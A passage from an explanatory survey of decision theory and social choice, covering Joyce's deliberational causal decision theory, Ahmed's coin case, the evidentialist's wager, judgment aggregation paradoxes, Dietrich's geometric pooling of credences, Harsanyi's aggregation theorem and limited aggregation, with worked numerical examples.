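At 0.5 he has nothing left to revise. He still has to go somewhere, but leaning towards either city would restart the process. Joyce says he should now "pick", that is, settle on one of several equally good acts without regard to their utilities.

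The same procedure leads to a firm decision in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes is better at every step, so the woman's credence that she will do it rises towards 1. When it is close to 1, she is almost sure that the opaque box is empty, but both boxes are still worth 11,000 to her and the opaque box alone 10,000.

Joyce's own example in 2009 was Murder Lesion, which the philosopher Andy Egan had published in 2007 as a counterexample to the causal theory. Someone is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and holding fire 0. In her population, 30% have a brain lesion that makes them miss, and people with the lesion are far more likely to shoot than people without it. At first sight, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Egan thought that the causal theory therefore requires her to shoot, and that this is plainly wrong because 75% of those who shoot have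 the lesion.

Joyce replies that the figure of 4 leaves out some of the agent's evidence. Her preference for shooting is itself a sign of the lesion, and once she allows for this, her credence that she has it rises to 0.5, where shooting and holding fire are both worth 0. The reply shows that the theory doesn't require her to shoot, but the theory still permits it, which won't satisfy anyone who shares Egan's view that only holding fire is rational. Joyce is also unsure how the agent should revise her other beliefs as her credences about her act change. One method leaves her 60% likely to shoot and another leaves her 40% likely, though both end with shooting worth 0.

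### Ahmed's coin

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed adds a merchant to the Damascus story. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a coin to decide where the man goes, and Death cannot predict how it will land. If survival is worth 10 and the fee is 0.1, paying for the toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. A man who chooses a city for himself has only a 10% chance of living, so paying seems obviously sensible, and evidentialists agree that he should.

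On the causal theory, he should never pay. U(Aleppo) and U(Damascus) always add up to 10, so whatever he expects to do, at least one of the cities is worth 5 or more. Ahmed concludes that the theory is false.

According to Gallow, Joyce replies that people confuse two decisions. If the man must choose now between Aleppo, Damascus and the coin, he should deliberate until each city is worth 5 and then pick one. If he must choose between the coin and letting his future self pick a city, he should pay for the coin, because leaving the choice to his future self would expose him to a 90% risk of death. Joyce suggests that people want to pay in the first decision because they mistake it for the second.

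Gallow, who calls himself a lapsed causal decision theorist, can't see why the two decisions should differ. In both, deliberation ends before the picking starts, and Death can predict the picking equally well. Joyce can answer that "picking" is not an option in the first decision, where the only options are the two cities and the coin. But the man knows that if he turns down the coin he will end up picking, and that people who pick usually die. Someone who wants to live seems to have no reason to care how the options are listed.

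Lu defends the causal theory differently, by asking how Death can foresee every human decision but not a coin toss. Lu argues that the story is incomplete until someone explains this, and that on several plausible explanations the case for paying is much less clear. However, the objection to the causal theory doesn't require such a powerful predictor. In Gallow's version, the predictor is right only 60% of the time, and a coin still raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%.

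Aversion to risk doesn't help the causal theory here either. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* considers how Joyce's approach to deliberation fits with Buchak's theory of risk. In Ahmed's case, though, once the man's credences have settled, each city gives him an even chance of living, and so does the coin, so even a very cautious man has no reason to pay the fee.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein argue that both theories fail on problems of this general kind, and propose a third, functional decision theory. Ahmed was due to speak to the Choice Group in autumn 2019, according to an LSE newsletter (2019).

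### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2019) argue in *The evidentialist's wager* that an altruist who is unsure which decision theory is right should usually do what evidential decision theory recommends, even if she thinks it is probably false. Vallinder, who has a doctorate from LSE, presented the argument to the Choice Group on 7 October 2020, and the paper came out in the *Journal of Philosophy* the following year. Its acknowledgements mention Christian Tarsney, Hayden Wilkinson and an anonymous referee, but not the Choice Group.

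Their example replaces the money with doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The first box holds one dose, and the second holds ten if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and none otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the second box has an evidential value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both has a value of 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1. The wrong choice therefore loses 8.8 lives on the evidential theory and one life on the causal theory.

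The first premise is that an agent who is unsure which theory is right should hedge, giving weight to what is at stake on each theory as well as to her credence in it. MacAskill and colleagues support this with two cases. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most people would give up the gum. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either nothing or another million doses and some gum. Most people would take both boxes. Each theory gives the same advice in both cases, so neither can explain why people switch, but hedging can.

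If the agent should be unsure about decision theories, she should presumably also be unsure about rules for hedging, and about rules for choosing between those rules, without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. They claim only that if people should hedge, they should generally follow the evidential theory.

Hedging alone does not settle the example. An agent with a credence of only 0.01 in the evidential theory would compare 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 in favour of one box with 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of both, and would take both. The evidential stakes would have to be more than 11.25 times as high for the agent to take only one.

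The second premise is that other people who decide as she does raise the stakes on the evidential theory only. Suppose that others face similar boxes, and that her taking one box is evidence that each of them is 1% more likely to do the same. The causal stakes stay at one life, because her choice has no effect on what the others do. On the evidential theory, each person adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes. With 1,025 such people the total is 8.8 + 90.2 = 99 lives, and 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, which matches the causal side. With any more people, the comparison favours taking one box. A selfish agent could ignore these people, since their cures are worth nothing to her.

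The third premise is that enough such people almost certainly exist. MacAskill and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10 quadrillion future human lives. The argument needs only about one in ten trillion of these people to face a similar choice and to make choices correlated with the agent's to this small degree.

### Comparing the stakes

The argument depends on counting a life saved as equally valuable on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the theories differ over which probabilities to use, not over what is worth having. Joyce and Bradley accept a similar view of value, although Joyce is a causal decision theorist.

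An objection to the wager's scale comes from the debate over total and average utilitarianism, which judge a population by the sum and the average of its members' welfare, respectively. If the two theories are scaled to agree about the stakes in a world with one person, then in a world of a billion people an extra unit of welfare for everyone matters a billion times more on the total view, so anyone who hedges between the theories will nearly always follow that view. The philosopher Brian Hedden, among others, has taken this as a reason to reject such a scale, and the wager's scale might seem to favour the evidential theory in the same way.

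MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which the causal theory has the higher stakes on their scale. An agent can win money for a good charity from two boxes, the first holding $10,000 and the second $20,000 or nothing. Her evil twin, who always chooses as she does, faces boxes with half as much money and will give his winnings to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as her charity does good. The causal stakes are $10,000. The evidential stakes would be $9,600 without the twin, but his choice halves them to $4,800. If she has equal credence in the two theories, she should follow the causal one.

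This shows that the scale doesn't favour the evidential theory by definition. It may still do so in practice, because MacAskill and colleagues think that such cases are rare and that an agent with one correlated twin will almost always have many others. Their abstract also introduces hedging for theories in which one's credences "aren't very different", yet in their main example one theory is 99 times more credible than the other. A reader who accepts hedging between roughly equally credible theories might well refuse to let a large enough population outweigh such a large difference in credence.

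### Counting the agents

The other doubtful premise concerns the people who decide as the agent does. There could also be people who tend to take both boxes when she takes one, and if the two groups were the same size, their choices would cancel out. MacAskill and colleagues answer that, unless she has reason to think she is special, she should expect more people to resemble her than to do the opposite. They add that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If most people did the opposite, the evidential theory would itself recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher on that theory.

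The point about coincidence is weaker than it seems, because the evidential value of an act depends on what the agent expects. She could be sure that the two groups are unequal without knowing which is larger. If she thought each possibility equally likely, and the imbalance equally big either way, her act would give her no overall evidence about what the others do. The argument therefore depends on the claim that people mostly resemble her. That is plausible for people who reason about such problems in similar ways, but much less so for a distant stranger who has never heard of decision theory.

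Many cosmologists think the universe may be infinite, in which case it could contain infinitely many exact copies of the agent. This would guarantee enough correlated agents, but it makes the outcomes harder to compare. Infinitely many people get the cure whether each copy saves ten lives or one, so in ordinary arithmetic the two totals are the same. MacAskill and colleagues therefore compare the expected value of each act within larger and larger regions around the agent. If she has any credence above zero in the evidential theory, however small, taking one box has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size.

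On this method, however, the ranking of an agent's acts depends on where people are. Moving the people saved by those who do the opposite closer to her can reverse the ranking, even though everyone is as well off as before. This violates the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds with the same people at the same levels of welfare are equally good. The philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that those who keep the principle, along with some other plausible assumptions, must accept that many infinite worlds cannot be ranked. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about an infinite universe to people who want to avoid that result.

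## Whether a group can be a rational agent

Courts, committees and governments often have to answer several connected questions, and outsiders expect their answers to be as consistent as one person's. But when the members disagree, simple ways of combining their views can produce a group position that no rational person could hold.

### Judgments

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

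| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet most of them find that there was a contract, most find that the defendant broke it, and most find that he is not liable. The defendant wins if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the first two questions and infers liability from the results.

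The example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) show that the problem extends far beyond courts. In one case, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Most think the danger is serious, most think the device is effective and most think the loss of pay is bearable. Yet all three vote against the plan, because each rejects a different one of these reasons for it. A group's decisions can also become inconsistent over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then find in September that most members oppose cutting any other spending.

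Other rules besides majority voting have this fault. List and Pettit prove that if a group has to judge two propositions, P and Q, along with "both P and Q" and its negation, no rule for combining the members' judgments meets all six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How a group could give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works whatever the members think, provided each of them is rational | Bring the members' views closer together before voting |
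| Anonymity | It makes no difference which members hold which views | Let one person decide |
| Systematicity | The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on it, and in the same way for every proposition | Vote on some propositions and deduce the rest |
| Completeness | The group accepts each proposition or its negation | Accept only what a very large majority supports |
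| Consistency | The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation | Live with contradictions |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts | Refuse to draw conclusions |

The judges' votes prove this for three members. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q "the defendant broke it". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". By anonymity and systematicity, the court must treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept "both P and Q", which implies P, but it has rejected P.

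List and Pettit regard the last two options as hopeless, since a group with such views could hardly act on them. Giving up completeness is safer. If there are k questions and the group accepts only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, fewer than 1/k of the members reject each accepted answer. At least one member therefore accepts them all, so they must be consistent. But the group may leave questions undecided. With three questions and three judges, the rule requires unanimity, and the court in the example would decide nothing.

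Universal domain matters less if the members' disagreements have a simple structure. Suppose the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, so its views are consistent because that person's are. Discussion may bring a group closer to this pattern, but it can't guarantee it.

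Systematicity seems the easiest condition to give up. A careful person would use their findings on the contract and the breach to decide on liability, but systematicity forbids the court to do so. Voting on the premises lets the court use its findings, and suits courts well because the law settles which questions come first. The workers have no such law, and voting on the premises would commit them to a sacrifice that every one of them opposes. They also might not agree on what the premises are, since someone who is sure that the sacrifice is a mistake could reasonably conclude that the danger is not so serious after all.

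### Credences and values

Judgments of this kind are all or nothing, but choice under uncertainty also requires credences and utilities. On 12 May 2021, Franz Dietrich spoke to the Choice Group about combining these (LSE, *Events for May 2021*, 2021). In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) asks whether a group can meet the standards that orthodox theory sets for individuals. The group would have to maximise expected utility at any given time and update its credences by Bayes's rule (conditionalization) when its members learned something.

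He answers that it can, but in only one way. He adds two modest conditions. The first is that if the members have the same credences and are all indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too. The second is that the group's attitudes must change continuously as the members' do. It follows that the group must combine utilities linearly, by taking a weighted sum, and credences geometrically. To combine credences, it raises each member's credence in a state to a power that reflects the member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that its credences in all the states add up to 1. For two members with equal weight, this means taking the square root of the product of their credences in each state, then rescaling.

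Suppose two people have the credences below and then learn that state 3 is false. The last column gives the new credence in state 1 after updating each row by Bayes's rule.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 1 after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Second person | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.667 |
| Geometric pool | 0.388 | 0.224 | 0.388 | 0.634 |

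A group that averages first and then updates has a credence of 0.667 in state 1. If it waits for its members to update and then averages their new credences, it gets (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.625. The order makes no difference with geometric pooling. Pooling the updated credences gives √(0.75 × 0.5) = 0.612 for state 1 and √(0.25 × 0.5) = 0.354 for state 2. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.634 for state 1, the same as pooling before updating.

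Geometric pooling works because it depends on ratios. The first person thinks state 1 is three times as likely as state 2, and the second thinks they are equally likely, so the group thinks state 1 is √(3 × 1), or about 1.73, times as likely as state 2. Learning that state 3 is false doesn't change these ratios. In the old average, the first person's opinion about states 1 and 2 counts double, because she gave them a total credence of 0.8 and the second person gave them only 0.4. After the news, each person gives states 1 and 2 a total credence of 1, so their opinions count equally.

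An opponent could exploit a group that averages its members' latest credences. Before the news, the group would pay up to 66.7 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in state 1 and refunds the price in state 3. After the news, it would sell the same ticket for 62.5 cents. The group could protect itself by updating its old average instead of averaging its members' new credences, but then its opinion would no longer depend only on theirs.

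The theorem excludes cases with exactly two states. If one of two states turns out to be false, everyone becomes certain of the other, and averaging causes no conflict.

One advantage of averaging is that the result doesn't depend on how finely the group divides up the possibilities. If the two people treat states 2 and 3 as a single state, their average credence in state 1 is still 0.4, but the geometric figure drops from 0.388 to 0.380. Dietrich replies that an ideally rational group would always use the finest division. He adds that real people tend to change their credences when they think of new possibilities, so averages are not stable in practice either. The first reply is enough if the question is whether a fully rational group is possible, but it is less help to a committee that has to choose a list of possibilities. Geometric pooling also gives every member with some weight a veto,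 because one credence of 0 makes the product 0, however confident the others are.

A rational group may also have to overrule its members when they are unanimous. Dietrich adapts an example in which two gentlemen consider fighting a duel. Each is 85% confident of winning. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, so he expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel. The second values winning at 1 and losing at 0, so he expects 0.85. Not fighting is worth 0 to both, so both want to fight. But their average utility is 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second does, and pooling their credences makes the two results about equally likely, so the pair, as a group, should not fight. Economists call such agreement spurious because it rests on conflicting beliefs. Dietrich's condition about shared indifference applies only to people with the same credences, so the group can refuse the duel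 without violating it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

If people agree about all the probabilities, only their values remain to be combined, and Dietrich's theorem then implies a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that both the individuals and a social observer, who ranks outcomes for society as a whole, follow expected utility theory. He also assumed a Pareto principle. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) uses a version in which a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. Given these assumptions, the observer must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

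In their proof, Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and neither likes coconuts, which have a utility of 0 for both. The proof uses two ways of handing out fruit by tossing a coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. If V is the observer's utility, with V = 0 when both get coconuts, then

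½ × V(apple, strawberry) = ½ × V(apple, coconut) + ½ × V(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both people what they like is the value of giving only Ann what she likes plus the value of giving only Bob what he likes. When only Ann's fruit varies, the Pareto principle requires the observer to rank the outcomes as she does, so V(apple, coconut) is Ann's utility multiplied by some weight. By the same reasoning, the value of giving only Bob what he likes is Bob's utility multiplied by some weight.

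One can deny that the tosses are equally good, because the first always treats Ann and Bob alike, while the second is certain to give a coconut to only one of them. Voorhoeve and the economist Marc Fleurbaey, among others, have rejected the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects but kept it for certain outcomes. Diamond's kidney case challenges the other assumption, that the observer should follow expected utility theory.

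Amartya Sen accepted the theorem but denied that it establishes utilitarianism, calling it "primarily a representation theorem". Utilitarians add up welfare, but Harsanyi's utilities come from preferences between gambles, and the theorem does not show that they measure welfare. Suppose Ann and Bob are cautious people whose utilities are the square roots of their welfare. If one policy gives them welfare levels of 100 and 0, and another gives them 49 each, utilitarians prefer the first, by 100 to 98. An observer who adds up their utilities prefers the second, by 14 to 10, and so looks more like a prioritarian.

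John Weymark, who developed Sen's criticism, pointed out that even the adding is a matter of convention. If the same preferences were represented by other numbers, such as the cubes of the expected utilities, the observer's formula would no longer be a simple sum. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark later granted that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse had noted, but he still did not think it vindicated Harsanyi. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own that utilities could fail to match.

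Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher at the CNRS in Paris, took a different approach in his Choice Group talk of 31 October 2012, which LSE (2012) announced as "The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) set out the argument in full in a paper of the same title, in which they thank the seminar. They start with an observer who is a classical utilitarian and ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They assume that this observer can extend the ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the ranking must also follow a weighted sum of the utilities that people reveal in gambles. Given some technical conditions, both sums can produce the same ranking only if each person's utility is their welfare on a different scale. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore maximise a weighted sum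 of welfare.

If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, no sum of utilities with positive weights always ranks options as total welfare does. The utilitarian prefers welfare levels of 100 for Ann and 0 for Bob to 49 each, and also prefers 0 for Ann and 100 for Bob to 49 each. If Ann's utility has weight a and Bob's has weight b, the first preference requires 10a > 7a + 7b and the second requires 10b > 7a + 7b. Adding these gives 10(a + b) > 14(a + b), which is impossible for positive weights.

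Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that their argument does not make the weights equal, as utilitarianism requires. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption about gambles. If Ann and Bob really are cautious about their own welfare, no utilitarian can meet Harsanyi's conditions, and the argument does not apply. Fleurbaey and Mongin are probably right that it would be inconsistent for Harsanyi to deny this assumption, but Sen did not have to accept it. Their argument answers the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that attitudes to risk and amounts of welfare are separate.

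### Many small harms against one large one

Adding up welfare also has consequences that many people reject. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon imagines a man called Jones, trapped in a television station's transmitter room and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. But if we add up welfare, a large enough audience makes it right to wait.

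On 28 January 2026 Voorhoeve presented to the Choice Group a proposal he had developed with Norihito Sakamoto, an economist at Tokyo University of Science. According to LSE (2026), it aims to reconcile two judgments. The first is that we should prevent one early death rather than spare any number of other people a very minor harm. The second is that we should help the others instead if there are a great many of them and each faces a considerable harm, though one less bad than dying early. Views that accept both judgments are called limited aggregation.

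Limited aggregation faces a difficulty because harms come in many sizes. Enough lost limbs might outweigh one death, enough broken arms might outweigh those lost limbs, and so on down to mild headaches. If every step is right and the ranking is transitive, enough headaches outweigh a death. Liao and Lim (2024) count Patrick Tomlin and Alastair Norcross among the critics who argue that limited aggregation violates transitivity and other principles of rational choice. Joe Horton poses another dilemma. On some versions of limited aggregation, a group with the weaker case for help can overtake its rival even though the rival gains more new members with stronger claims. On others, two groups that would each lose separately can win when combined against the two that beat them. Hart replies in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that this is not fatal.

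Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, lists Voorhoeve's earlier view, from 2014, among those that give up transitivity. Sakamoto keeps transitivity and proves that doing so rules out combining two natural principles. Under the first, a large gain to the poorest person outweighs small losses to any number of rich people. Under the second, large gains to some fixed number of people, perhaps a thousand, outweigh a small loss to one person. A planner who follows both could help many poor people one at a time, each time imposing a small loss on all the rich. She could then take the gains back in small steps, each time giving a large benefit to a different thousand of the rich. With enough people, everyone could end up worse off, even though every step followed the principles.

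The principles can be compatible if the second concerns a share of the population instead of a fixed number. Sakamoto shows this with a formula that combines people's total shortfall below a poverty threshold with average welfare:

value = −λ × (total shortfall) + (1 − λ) × (average welfare).

Let λ be 0.2. Raising one person in a large population by 10 points, up to the threshold, adds about 2 to the value. If everyone else is above the threshold and loses 1 point, the value falls by at most 0.8, however many they are. If they each lose 5 points and stay above the threshold, it falls by about 4, which outweighs the one person's gain. But the result depends on how many people are unaffected. A loss of 5 points for each of a million people outweighs the gain if they are nearly the whole population, but not if they are 1% of it.

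The proposal Voorhoeve presented aims to reduce deprivation, reduce inequality and improve general welfare. The formula covers deprivation and general welfare, and Sakamoto suggests including inequality by giving worse-off people more weight in the average.

He also raises what he calls the Omelas objection to his formula, after the fictional city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Suppose the threshold is 0 and λ is again 0.2. Pushing one person from 0 down to −100 subtracts about 20, while raising millions of others from 100 to 200 adds about 80, so the formula counts the change as an improvement. Sakamoto answers that real policies seldom involve such a choice. He also considers capping how much anyone's welfare can count, but then large gains to people already well off would count for almost nothing.

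A concern for inequality counts against the trade in Omelas, but rules it out only if one very badly off person still has substantial weight among millions. But that weight can also be too large. Sakamoto describes a rival rule that gives each person about 1% less weight than the next worse-off person. In a population of a million, this rule ranks raising the worst-off person from 90 to 100 above raising 999,000 others from 100 to 300.
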